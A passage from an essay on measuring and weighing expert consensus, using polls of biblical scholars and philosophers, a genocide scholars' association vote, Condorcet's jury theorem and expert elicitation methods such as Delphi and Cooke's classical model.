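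The blogger attributes the result to the people who responded. In his Patheos post, Oropeza assumes that many were American, and suspects that European scholars would be more sceptical about Paul's authorship and scholars from other parts of the world more conservative. We can't test this from the totals. The respondents' specialisms are also unclear. The blogger calls them Pauline scholars, while Oropeza calls them members of the Society of Biblical Literature, which also includes specialists in the Hebrew Bible.

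Oropeza would trust a poll of 1,530 people more. A larger poll would reduce the effect of chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap this size, because a random sample of 153 would usually come within eight points of the true figure. Polling ten times as many volunteers of the same kind would give a more precise estimate, but only for the kind of scholar who volunteers.

Scholars may also have changed their minds. Oropeza sees a possible trend away from the view that the letters are pseudonymous, while the blogger doubts there has been any massive shift. Philosophers' views changed only modestly between the two PhilPapers surveys. If biblical scholars change their minds about as slowly, differences in wording and respondents explain most of the gap. Giving Foster's form to another British conference audience would help test this.

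### Ehrman's "critical scholars"

Bart Ehrman claims that most critical scholars "do not think" Paul wrote Ephesians. In Foster's audience, 64% did not think Paul wrote it, counting the undecided. Only 39% positively thought he did not, or 52% of those who took a side. But Foster's audience was at a British conference, which is not the group Ehrman was describing. Steefen (2025), a member of Ehrman's blog forum, reproduces his explanation of whom he means, apparently in condensed form, in *Bart Explains "Most/The Majority of Critical Scholars"*.

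A reader who had met Darrell Bock of Dallas Theological Seminary, an evangelical college, told Ehrman that Bock said "most scholars" think Luke wrote the Gospel of Luke and John wrote the Gospel of John. Ehrman has written that "most scholars" don't think John wrote the Gospel of John. If both men meant the same group of scholars, at least one of them was wrong.

Ehrman's explanation is that conservative evangelicals mostly meet people who share their views, and so think those views are more common than they are. Their colleagues, students and administrators are evangelicals, and at broader conferences they tend to associate with one another. He adds that Bock and Craig Keener do talk to other scholars. The same could happen to anyone with like-minded colleagues, including professors at secular universities, but it doesn't always. In the philosophers' Metasurvey, people slightly underestimated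 support for their own views.

Ehrman cites his own knowledge of the field and what the leading doctoral programmes teach, including those at Princeton, Harvard, Yale, Emory and Chicago. He says their positions on key questions differ from those taught at Dallas and at the Southern Baptist seminaries. He admits that he doesn't know what proportion of all scholars are evangelical. He says he tries to write "most scholars" instead of "most critical scholars" only when he is sure that evangelicals agree too, though his claim about John's Gospel shows that he hasn't always done so.

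This is a fair defence of a narrow claim. Anyone who doubted the claim could ask the New Testament professors at the universities he lists about Ephesians. We would learn what an influential group of American professors think, but rather less about the views of professors at Edinburgh or Tübingen.

Counting only "critical" scholars becomes a problem when the word describes how a scholar thinks. Ehrman says that some scholars call themselves critical but, after surveying all the evidence, conclude precisely what they thought before. That is a real failing, but it is hard to see from outside, so people may infer it from a scholar's conclusion. They may consider a scholar from a conservative college uncritical for deciding that Paul wrote Ephesians, but open-minded for deciding that he didn't. Classifying scholars as critical by their conclusions guarantees a majority for the favoured conclusion.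 If a pollster had judged 26 of the 39 people who said "yes" in Foster's poll to be uncritical and removed them, the "no" share would have risen from 39% to 51%.

Ehrman denies that he uses "critical" to mean "not conservative". He points out that he learned critical scholarship at a Presbyterian seminary, and says that people of every persuasion fail to question their own views. His readers have suggested tests that don't depend on a scholar's conclusions. One is whether the scholar's views have changed over time. Another is whether bosses and colleagues would react with interest or alarm if the scholar contradicted the doctrine that the Bible contains no errors. Either test would be fairer than looking at conclusions, but a pollster would struggle to apply it to hundreds of people.

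Sceptics can fall outside the majority too. In *The Letters of Paul in their Roman Literary Context*, Livesey (2024) argues that even the seven undisputed letters are pseudonymous, a view that a few nineteenth-century scholars also held. When Steefen asked how long critical scholars need before a majority can accept or reject a new book like this, Ehrman replied that most of them will not read it. So "most scholars reject Livesey's argument" might be false even if hardly any accept it, because scholars who have never read the argument haven't rejected it.

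### A vote by a learned society

Learned societies sometimes vote on contested questions, and the result can look like a count of expert opinion. On 31 August 2025, members of the International Association of Genocide Scholars passed the *IAGS Resolution on the Situation in Gaza*, which declares that Israel's conduct in Gaza is genocide as the 1948 UN convention defines it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Israel's Foreign Ministry called the statement disgraceful and said it was based on lies by Hamas. The vote is evidence only of what experts think, and whether the declaration is correct depends on the law and the facts of the war.

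The Media Line's *Only 28% of Scholars Association's Members Voted on Gaza Genocide Resolution* reports 108 votes in favour, 18 against and three abstentions. The widely reported 86% in favour excludes the abstentions, and including them makes it 84%. The association has about 500 members, of whom roughly 22% voted for the resolution. Turnout was 26% on that membership figure, or 28% by the association's own count, which implies about 460 members. Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, puts turnout at 22%, based on 600 members. The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper, reported that 28% of members had voted in favour, mistaking turnout for support.

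The association passes a resolution if more than 20% of paid-up members vote and two-thirds of the voters approve. Anyone can join for as little as $30 a year, without academic qualifications. The association says it admits artists, advocates, survivors and people without doctorates so that those with conventional credentials don't have all the influence. It also says that most of its members are academics.

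Sara Brown, a genocide scholar who served two terms on the association's advisory board and works for the American Jewish Committee, objected to the procedure. Tress (2025) reports in *Genocide scholar says group pushed through Israel condemnation without debate* that the leadership promised an online discussion and then cancelled it, and refused to circulate dissenting opinions on the members' email list or name the drafters. Emily Sample, an executive board member, replied that the rules don't require a discussion, that few members had asked for one, and that scholars can argue in articles. The association added that members had 30 days to vote and that the turnout was normal for its resolutions.

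Critics also objected to the membership. After the vote, people showed that the association didn't check credentials by joining under names such as "Adolf Hitler" and "Emperor Palpatine", but they joined too late to affect the result. The JC also repeats a doubtful claim that membership had jumped from about 150 before the Hamas attack of October 2023 to more than 500. The association already had about 500 members in 2015, and the figure of 150 comes from its public directory in October 2023, which didn't necessarily include every member.

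Within days, critics published a letter asking the association to withdraw the resolution. They argued that it ignored Hamas's part in the deaths, failed to consider explanations other than an intent to destroy a group, and misstated a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Tress (2025) notes in *Genocide experts demand ‘scholars’ group rescind accusation against Israel* that the letter's 178 signatories outnumbered the resolution's supporters. This comparison is weak evidence of expert opinion, because only people who agree with a letter sign it, and nobody knows how many others saw this one and declined. The signatories also included people and bodies that would not belong in a poll of scholars, among them a museum, according to JTA's *Hundreds of scholars call on genocide scholars group to retract declaration*. Norman Goda, a historian who criticises the resolution, found a veterinarian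 among the self-described experts who had signed an earlier letter on the other side.

Both sides have also guessed at the views of the members who didn't vote. Sample said the voters represented a much larger share of the association that supported the resolution. Brown thought many members hadn't voted because they didn't feel qualified. Support among all 500 members could be anywhere between 22% and 96%, and the vote can't narrow that range. The turnout was normal, but that doesn't help, because the association's votes may never have captured the views of the majority who don't take part.

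A resolution is also an imprecise way to find out what people believe. Members cast a single vote on this one, which combined the finding of genocide with casualty figures, findings of war crimes and demands on governments. Someone who accepted the finding of genocide but distrusted the figures might have voted either way. The resolution's central claim is also about a legal definition, and the association's members include historians, sociologists and literary scholars as well as lawyers.

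In the vote, 108 members of the association endorsed the finding, and supporters outnumbered opponents six to one among those who chose to vote. This is good evidence that the view has substantial support in the field, but weak evidence of how much. Sergey Vasiliev, a professor of international law who is not a member, went further and told Reuters that the assessment had become "mainstream within academia" (van den Berg, 2025, *Genocide scholars confirm Israel is committing genocide in Gaza*). He may be right, but that is his own judgement of the field, like Ehrman's of biblical studies. Of the headlines The Media Line collected, Reuters' "genocide scholars association says" was more accurate than The Guardian's "world's top genocide scholars say", because it named the body that had voted.

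A society's official position can also depend on which of its members make the final decision. On 10 January 2026, members of the American Historical Association passed two resolutions at a business meeting that 360 people attended. The next day, the association's elected council vetoed both (American Historical Association, 2026). Anyone who treated the association's position as the opinion of American historians would have had to report that this opinion had reversed in a day.

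### Choosing the expert population

Anyone who counts experts has to decide what qualifies a person as one. The organisers of the PhilPapers survey mostly used university posts, and the genocide scholars' association used payment of an annual fee. A much-quoted count of scholars' views on whether Jesus's tomb was empty used publications. A doctorate is easy to check, but requiring one would exclude some independent scholars who know a subject well and admit some professors who haven't studied it since they were students.

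A narrower group of specialists knows more about a question but may have unusual reasons for studying it, as the large share of theists among philosophers of religion suggests. A poll on whether Paul wrote Ephesians could survey people who publish on Paul, everyone who teaches the New Testament, or all biblical scholars. On a charge of genocide, international lawyers are the natural group to ask whether the legal definition fits, while historians of the region may be better placed to judge what happened. A poll of both groups would need to report their answers separately.

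Ehrman's list of doctoral programmes leaves out evangelical seminaries, so in practice it selects by religious confession as well as by institution. A pollster doesn't have to decide whether those seminaries belong on the list. Revington (2026), in *Which Books and Scholars Have Been the Most Influential*, analyses a 2024 survey of biblical scholars inside and outside the Canadian Society of Biblical Studies, which asked whether they had a faith background. If a poll on Ephesians recorded the same information, along with each respondent's employer, readers who disagreed about who counts as a critical scholar could each calculate the level of agreement under their own definition.

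Writers can easily overlook language and region. An English-speaking writer, for example, may not notice that everyone in a poll works in English. Foster describes the seven-letter view as German in origin and still common in German scholarship. A recent German handbook edited by Oda Wischmeyer puts 2 Thessalonians, Colossians and Ephesians in a secondary group and the Pastoral letters even further from Paul. In Nottingham, 57% of respondents thought Paul wrote 2 Thessalonians, but if the same form had been handed out at a conference in Germany, a majority might well have said he didn't.

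## When agreement among experts is evidence

A poll can show how many experts hold a view, but most readers want to know whether the view is true. The argument from consensus connects the two. For a question with two possible answers, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each expert is likelier to be right than someone tossing a coin.
2. The experts reached their answers independently of one another.
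3. They did not become experts because of the answer they already favoured.
4. Therefore, if most of them agree on an answer, their agreement makes that answer likelier to be true.

Agreement among experts supports a view only if they would be more likely to agree on it if it were true than if it were false. If a college fires anyone who denies that Paul wrote Ephesians, its remaining staff will all say that he wrote it, whether or not he did, so their agreement is no evidence about who wrote the letter.

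### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how strong the argument is when its premises hold. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and one judge's mistake never makes another's more likely. On average, about 40 judges will be wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 are, which rarely happens, so it is right about 98% of the time. The figure is 75% with 11 judges and approaches 100% as the number of judges grows.

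The theorem also applies to judges who do worse than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority verdict of 101 judges is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding judges makes an error more likely. A large majority therefore doesn't help someone who has no reason to think the experts do better than chance.

### Do experts do better than chance?

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. Historians rarely do, but a discovery occasionally settles a question. Arthur Evans, who excavated Knossos on Crete, was sure that the clay tablets he found there in a script called Linear B were not in Greek. The architect Michael Ventris expected a language related to Etruscan, until his own decipherment in 1952 showed that it was Greek. Two mistakes are too few to give a success rate, so someone would have to collect many questions that later discoveries settled and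 find out what most experts had thought about each one beforehand.

When nothing settles a question, disagreement among experts still limits how many of them can be right. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 67% of those who answered the question about God supported atheism and 19% theism, so at most 67% were right. If exactly one of the three main theories in normative ethics is true, at most 37% supported the right one, which is little better than the one-in-three chance of guessing it.

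David Chalmers, who ran the PhilPapers surveys with David Bourget, argues in The Philosophers' Magazine's *David Chalmers argument junkie* that philosophy has seen no "large collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions. If philosophers had converged on the truth, most of them would now agree, but on most big questions they don't. According to his summary in *papers on metaphilosophy*, Chalmers also separates the ways philosophy makes progress from the ways it lags behind the hard sciences, and considers several explanations for the lag without settling on one.

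Agreement would not be enough for Chalmers either, because philosophers could converge on a mistake. Philosophy Now's *The P Word* gives the example of physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. Physicalism is the most popular view in the philosophy of mind, but Chalmers thinks it is probably wrong, and the article takes the same view.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) also finds no convergence on the big questions, even though professional philosophers have long been publishing more and more. It lists Stoljar, Frances and Cappelen among the more optimistic writers on progress. Philosophers are divided on how much progress their subject has made. In 2020, 42% saw a lot, 47% a little and 4% none.

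Chalmers's argument is a good reason to doubt that individual philosophers are very reliable on the big questions, but a weaker reason to ignore what most of them think. Condorcet's 101 judges would typically split about 61 to 40, yet their majority would almost always be right. Whether a majority of philosophers deserves similar trust depends mostly on whether they judge independently. The argument also applies only to philosophy's big questions, so philosophers' failure to converge on free will is no reason to doubt that Paul wrote Romans.

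### Shared teachers and shared evidence

In the 2020 survey, 1,067 philosophers supported moral realism and 449 supported anti-realism. If both views were equally likely to begin with, and each philosopher judged independently with only a 51% chance of being right, a lead of 618 would make realism more than 50 billion times as likely as anti-realism. Hardly any realist would claim to be that certain. So if philosophers do better than chance on this question, their answers must carry far less evidence than those of 1,500 independent judges.

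Experts may agree because they had the same training. Helen De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, recalls the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and other statements, while most Harvard students tended to reject it. If a hundred Oxford philosophers accept the distinction because their teachers did, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than the teachers' agreement alone.

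Experts also follow one another. In the early twentieth century, the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and several other French physicists then reported seeing it, though N-rays do not exist. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Finnur Dellsén suggests that the mistake spread because of Blondlot's standing in French science. Physicists elsewhere could try to repeat the experiment, but when historians follow an eminent colleague, their claims may never face a comparable test.

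Experts who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. A good forgery can fool fifty historians who each examine it separately. Asking another historian won't help much, but asking a chemist about the ink might, because the chemist would rely on different evidence.

Statisticians have a formula for how much this kind of correlation reduces the value of a group. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then n judges count for about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The correlation is 0 when the judges err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. The table applies the formula to 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time.

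| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | How often their majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 98% |
| 0.05 | About 17 | 80% |
| 0.1 | About 9 | 73% |
| 0.2 | About 5 | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

At a correlation of 0.2, polling more people is almost useless, because even 10,000 judges would count for about five.

Condorcet's result is a theorem, but applying it to the effective number of judges is only an illustration. The formula for that number correctly describes how much an average varies, but it may not correctly predict how often a majority is right. Suppose the judges decide independently four times out of five and otherwise all copy one colleague. The correlation is again 0.2, but their majority is right about 90% of the time instead of 68%. The figure of 0.2 is also an assumption. Measuring the real correlation among biblical scholars' errors would require knowing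 when the scholars were wrong.

### Why so many philosophers of religion are theists

Specialists usually know a question better than their colleagues do, so their agreement might seem to deserve extra weight. However, their views may be the reason they chose the subject. The philosophy of religion is the best-studied case. De Cruz compares her own survey of 139 philosophers of religion with three earlier surveys:

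| Survey | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers | Philosophers of religion in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 72.3% | 11.6% | 47 |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 2016 | 73.1% | 23.9% | 271 |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 60.5% | 15% | 119 |
| De Cruz, 2018 | 61.1% | Not surveyed | 139 |

The gap has two main explanations. One is selection, in which people who already believe in God are more likely to enter the field. The other is learning, in which philosophers who study the arguments closely find that the case for God is better than their colleagues realise. The specialists' agreement is evidence for theism if learning explains the gap, but if selection does, the agreement reflects who finds the subject interesting and is very weak evidence about whether God exists.

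Selection could easily produce a gap of this size. If 190 of 1,000 philosophers are theists, and 20% of the theists and 2% of the others specialise in religion, that specialty will have 38 theists and 16 others. Theists will then make up 70% of it without anyone having changed their mind.

De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had entered the field. Coders sorted the written answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several. The most common reason was religious identity or experience (36%), followed by philosophical interest (33%) and education, such as an inspiring teacher (20%). 44% mentioned their religious identity, their upbringing or both. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their religion, and all ten of them were Christians. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *What It Is Like to Be a Philosopher* (2018), De Cruz said that outsiders overestimate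 how much the field is about defending religion, and that it may be closer to "faith seeking understanding". But she also wondered why, if that is so, philosophers of religion don't examine their religious assumptions more seriously.

Selection can matter even when believers are honest. Someone who enters the field to understand their faith still adds one to the count of theists, however scrupulously they argue.

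De Cruz also asked whether people's beliefs had changed. Twelve of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been religious believers, while only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. These figures don't show that philosophy tends to undermine belief, because the sample had far more believers to begin with. If everyone else in these groups had always held their present position, 86 of the 118 started as believers and 12 of them (14%) lost their faith, while 11 of the 32 who started as non-believers (34%) became theists. The share of theists therefore barely changed, from 73% to 72%.

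These figures fit selection better than learning, and so do those from the 2009 PhilPapers survey. In that survey, 77% of graduate students specialising in the philosophy of religion supported theism, slightly more than the 72% of specialists on the staff of leading departments. If years of study made people theists, the staff should have had the higher figure. Neither comparison is conclusive. The PhilPapers groups had fewer than 50 people each, De Cruz's respondents volunteered through a mailing list and blogs, and both surveys would have missed philosophers who lost their faith and then moved to another subject.

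Learning may also depend on what people believed at the start. De Cruz cites studies in which theist philosophers rated arguments for God's existence more highly than others did, and atheists did the same for arguments against it. Two specialists who disagree can therefore read the same article carefully and each become more confident in their own view.

Atheists can't simply cite the rest of the profession instead, because most philosophers have not specialised in these arguments, and religious students may be more likely to avoid philosophy or leave it. Surveys of current philosophers can't measure whether this happens. Citing writers on Jesus's resurrection raises a similar problem, because some of them are clergy.

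De Cruz concludes that influences such as upbringing clearly shape philosophers' views and should probably worry them. How much they should worry depends partly on whether the same evidence can rationally support more than one opinion. The philosopher Roger White thinks it can't, and compares getting a belief from one's upbringing to getting one from a pill that produces beliefs at random. De Cruz is more open to the possibility, and in 2020, 70% of philosophers said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. But even if every expert's belief is reasonable, a count of those beliefs may mostly reflect the experts' backgrounds.

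### When knowledge explains the agreement

Miller suggests judging agreement by asking what best explains it, which doesn't require knowing the truth in advance. If the best explanation is that the experts know the answer, the agreement is good evidence. Miller considers three rival explanations. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a broken watch. They may share misleading evidence or a prejudice they are unlikely to notice. Or they may have agreed for practical reasons, like the geneticists who hid their differences about radiation.

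According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus that meets three conditions: the experts use the same standards of evidence and basic concepts, several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and the experts are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree, and none can replace another. For example, varied evidence makes a fluke less likely, but experts who all share a prejudice may misread every kind of evidence in the same way.

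The view that Paul wrote Romans does well on all three. The scholars who accept it mostly use the same methods for studying ancient texts. The letter's style, theology and details of Paul's travel plans all support it. Catholics, Protestants, Jews and atheists accept it, although they disagree about whether what Paul wrote is true, so a shared religious motive is a poor explanation for their agreement.

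Philosophy does worse, especially on shared standards. In the 2020 survey, half of philosophers counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29% rejected it. If two ethicists agree that lying is usually wrong, but one relies on intuition and the other thinks it worthless, they have not checked each other's work the way two chemists might.

Miller's conditions are in some tension with each other. Experts usually learn common standards from the same teachers and textbooks, which makes their errors more alike. Experts in a field with no shared training would be more independent, but a reader would have less reason to think they understood the question in the same way.

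### Can experts agree too much?

Dellsén argues that for someone who can't assess the evidence directly, agreement among 95 of 100 experts is often better evidence than agreement among all 100, because complete agreement may be a sign that experts are copying one another.

In his example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. The layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which virtually all the others adopt the majority's view without looking at the evidence. Otherwise, the remaining 49 each assess the theory independently, with a 90% chance of accepting it if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the theory is true and there is no groupthink, the chance that exactly 44 of the 49 accept it, for a total of 95, is about 18%. The chance that all 49 accept it is only about 0.6%. That is lower than the 1% chance the layperson gave groupthink,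 so a unanimous result makes groupthink a serious possibility, in which case the last 49 votes add no evidence.

In this example, the theory gets the strongest support when 95 of the 100 experts agree with it. If all 100 agree, that still supports the theory, but only about as much as if 86 agreed.

Dellsén also proves a more general result. It assumes that experts who judge separately would practically never reach such wide agreement on a false theory. Let C stand for a large majority with some dissent, U for unanimity, T for the theory being true and G for groupthink. Then C is stronger evidence than U exactly when

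P(C | T, not G) / P(U | T, not G) > P(C | G) / P(U | G).

For Dellsén's argument to work, experts who judge a true theory for themselves must be more likely to dissent than experts who follow the majority. This is plausible for many theories, but Dellsén excludes questions on which experts could hardly be wrong by now, such as whether the Earth is round. He also treats groupthink as all or nothing. If experts merely learned from the same teachers, a vote of 95 to 5 would be weaker evidence, as a unanimous vote would be.

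All 109 people who returned Foster's questionnaire accepted that Paul wrote Romans. If scholars are very unlikely to be wrong about that, their unanimity is no reason for suspicion. But a reader who takes Livesey's doubts about the undisputed letters seriously might reasonably ask how many of the 109 had ever considered the question themselves. The question of whether to trust unanimity rarely comes up in philosophy, because few views have near-unanimous support.

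*When Consensus Acquits* describes a more extreme case, in which a compromised panel of judges agrees on a verdict whether or not the defendant is guilty. A unanimous vote then makes it more likely that the panel is compromised, so anyone who sees only the votes should give the verdict less weight. The paper distinguishes this from a cascade, in which later judges follow earlier ones. A cascade still provides some information, because the first judges had seen evidence. Similarly, if scholars all follow an early article on Ephesians, their agreement provides about as much evidence as that article, but it provides none if their college requires them to agree.

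### Are there moral experts?

People dispute whether anyone is an expert in ethics. They accept that moral philosophers know the literature, but disagree about whether moral philosophers are better than other people at telling right from wrong.

Peter Singer argued in a 1972 essay that moral philosophers are often better placed than other people to answer moral questions. They have practice in reasoning and in spotting bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they can work on moral problems full-time. These advantages matter because someone who thinks about organ sales for the first time may overlook an objection that specialists answered decades ago, or hold two opinions that contradict each other.

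A common objection, pressed by the philosopher Sarah McGrath, is that nobody can check whether ethicists are reliable. We trust a forecaster whose forecasts come true, but we can judge an ethicist's record only by our own moral opinions, which are what we wanted the expert to improve. Ethicists agree on easy cases, such as that slavery is wrong, but so does almost everyone else, so this agreement can't show that ethicists have any special skill.

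There is also evidence that training doesn't protect philosophers from irrelevant influences. De Cruz describes experiments in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had people with graduate degrees in philosophy judge trolley cases, then asked them whether using one person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Those who had considered pushing a man off a footbridge before they considered flipping a switch were less likely to say that it is. The order still affected their answers when the researchers encouraged them to reflect, even though philosophers have long debated the principle.

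Defenders of moral expertise can reply that doctors and judges are worth consulting even though they are also susceptible to such effects, and that striking order effects were rare in the PhilPapers survey. That is a fair reply to the claim that ethicists' opinions are worthless. But it doesn't show that those opinions are right more often than chance would predict, which the argument from consensus requires.

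Some people accept that moral experts may exist but object to relying on them. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who believes an act is wrong only because an expert said so doesn't understand why it is wrong, and that this understanding matters for acting well. This objection concerns how people use a report of consensus and leaves open whether the consensus is evidence.

It may help to separate agreement on moral verdicts from agreement on the arguments for them. Ethicists have a strong claim to know whether an argument is valid, relies on a false factual claim, or would also justify something its author rejects, but a weaker claim to know how much a patient's freedom should count against a risk to others. So 90% of bioethicists agreeing that a particular argument against embryo selection fails would be better evidence than 90% agreeing that embryo selection is permissible.

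### If moral realism is false

The argument from consensus works only if there is a truth for experts to find. Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes. If they are mistaken, a report that most ethicists think eating meat is wrong could still be accurate, but its significance would depend on which alternative to realism is right.

Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist. In their view, nothing is morally wrong, so ethicists who agreed that eating meat is wrong would all be mistaken. At most, a reader could learn from their agreement what ethicists are likely to recommend or which arguments they find persuasive.

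Expressivists think that calling something wrong expresses disapproval of it, or a similar attitude, instead of describing a fact. On this view, a report of consensus tells the reader which attitudes ethicists share. That can still be useful to someone with similar basic concerns. For example, a reader who hates cruelty but has never thought about farming may learn what that concern implies from ethicists who have considered the facts and removed contradictions. This reason to follow ethicists applies only to readers who share the concern.

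Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, for example if they were well informed and reasoned impartially. Agreement among ethicists could then be evidence in much the same way as under realism, provided their discussions resemble those conditions. Discussions in a field that left out most of the people its conclusions affect would resemble them less. Relativists tie moral truth to the standards of a particular society, so a survey of American bioethicists might be some evidence of American standards but little evidence of Japanese ones.

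Under any of these views, ethicists can still be right or wrong about whether an argument is consistent and whether its factual claims are true. A writer can therefore report their agreement without settling whether moral realism is true, as long as the report doesn't treat "most ethicists think it is wrong" as meaning "it is probably wrong". The writer can't justify that step by citing the 62% of philosophers who support moral realism, because using their support as evidence for realism already assumes that agreement among philosophers is a guide to the truth.

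## Drawing judgements from a panel when no answer can be checked

Surveys such as PhilPapers record opinions that experts already hold. In expert elicitation, an organiser asks a small panel precise questions, usually has its members compare their reasons, and combines their answers by a rule chosen in advance. Engineers use it to estimate the chance that a dam will fail, and ecologists use it to estimate how many animals of a rare species survive. Later events sometimes show whether such a panel was right, but this almost never happens with interpretive questions. Some elicitation methods are better suited than others to questions whose answers can't be checked.

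### Panels that exchange reasons

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND, an American research institute, in the early 1950s. A facilitator sends every panel member the same questionnaire, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names. Members can revise their answers, and those whose answers are far from the middle explain why. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing, often after two to four. Anonymity makes it easier for members to contradict a famous colleague or to back down.

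In an early trial of the Delphi method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs Soviet planners would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the highest was about twice the lowest. Nobody ever found out the right number, so the trial shows that Delphi can produce agreement but not that the agreement is correct. Some members may have changed their answers because they heard a good argument, and others because they were tired of being the odd one out. A facilitator can partly tell these apart by asking for a reason with every change.

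In the Sheffield protocol, from the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, panel members meet and first read a dossier of the evidence. Each then privately writes down a plausible range for the unknown quantity, its median (the value it is equally likely to be above or below) and its quartiles, which divide the ranges below and above the median into two equally likely parts. The facilitator shows everyone all the answers, and the members discuss why they differ. Finally, they agree on one set of judgements, which should be what a rational, impartial observer would think after hearing the discussion, even if it doesn't match what any member believes.

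The IDEA protocol takes its name from its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Members look into the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest one and a best guess. They then see one another's answers under code names and discuss the differences. Each member gives a second private answer, and the facilitator combines the second answers, usually by averaging. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, so members don't have to agree.

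All three methods can handle a question like "How probable is it that Paul composed or dictated Ephesians?" Discussion would soon reveal if one member was also counting a letter that a colleague wrote with Paul's approval. But the Sheffield protocol's impartial observer causes problems on religious questions. If a panel considers whether Jesus's tomb was empty, a Christian and an atheist may disagree about how open to miracles an impartial person would be, which repeats their original disagreement.

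IDEA seems the best fit, provided the organiser publishes the individual answers from both rounds. The second answers draw on more evidence, but discussion can also spread one member's mistake to the others, and a panel with correlated judgements is equivalent to fewer independent experts than it has members. Readers can compare the two sets to see how far the discussion moved people, but not whether it moved them towards the truth. If a panel gives Paul's authorship a 30% chance, no later event is likely to show that it should have said 60%.

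### Cooke's test questions

Averaging gives every expert the same weight, even if some are much better judges than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the classical model, which weights experts by their performance. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer ten or more test questions. The organiser knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answer falls into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run.

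The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. Let *pᵢ* be the expected share for interval *i* and *sᵢ* the share of true answers that actually fell there. The mismatch is

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

With *N* test questions, the organiser compares 2*N* × *I* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large this number gets by chance. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. It is 1 for a perfect fit and close to 0 for a very poor one.

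An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with an even spread over all the values the panel considers plausible. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, scaled so the weights add to 100%. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The table shows three invented experts after 20 test questions, with a cut-off of 0.05.

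| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 56% |
| B | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 44% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0003–0.0004 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most precise, but the truth fell outside C's ranges 10 times out of 20, when it should have done so about twice. In an ordinary meeting, C might well have persuaded the other two.

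The model needs test questions from the same domain as the real ones, because someone who judges one subject well may judge another badly. For Ephesians, the test questions would have to be about ancient letters whose disputed authorship was settled by later discoveries, and a panel would struggle to find ten. An organiser could ask scholars to date manuscripts shortly before a laboratory does, but that would test their skill at judging handwriting, which may have little to do with recognising an imitator of Paul.

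Ethics has no suitable test questions because, as in Sarah McGrath's objection to moral expertise, any answer key would consist of someone's moral opinions. Cooke's formula can't calculate weights without test questions, so the organiser has to go back to weighting the experts equally.

### Inferring competence from agreement

Cultural consensus theory estimates how much each person knows when the correct answers are unknown. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published it in 1986. It relies on the fact that people who know the answers to a test agree with one another, while people who guess agree only by chance.

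For yes-or-no questions, a person's competence *D* is the probability that they know the answer. If they don't, they guess, and are right half the time. Two people with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they always agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. Their rate of agreement *M* is therefore

*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2, which rearranges to 2*M* − 1 = *D*₁*D*₂.

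The quantity 2*M* − 1 is agreement corrected for guessing. It is 0 for two people who match half the time and 1 for two who always match.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Anna and Ben agree on 71% of them, Anna and Clara on 74%, and Ben and Clara on 78%. Corrected for chance agreement, these figures become 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56. Multiplying the two that involve Anna and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.42 × 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.36, so her competence is 0.6. Ben's is 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7, and Clara's is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. With lucky guesses included, they would get 80%, 85% and 90% of the answers right.

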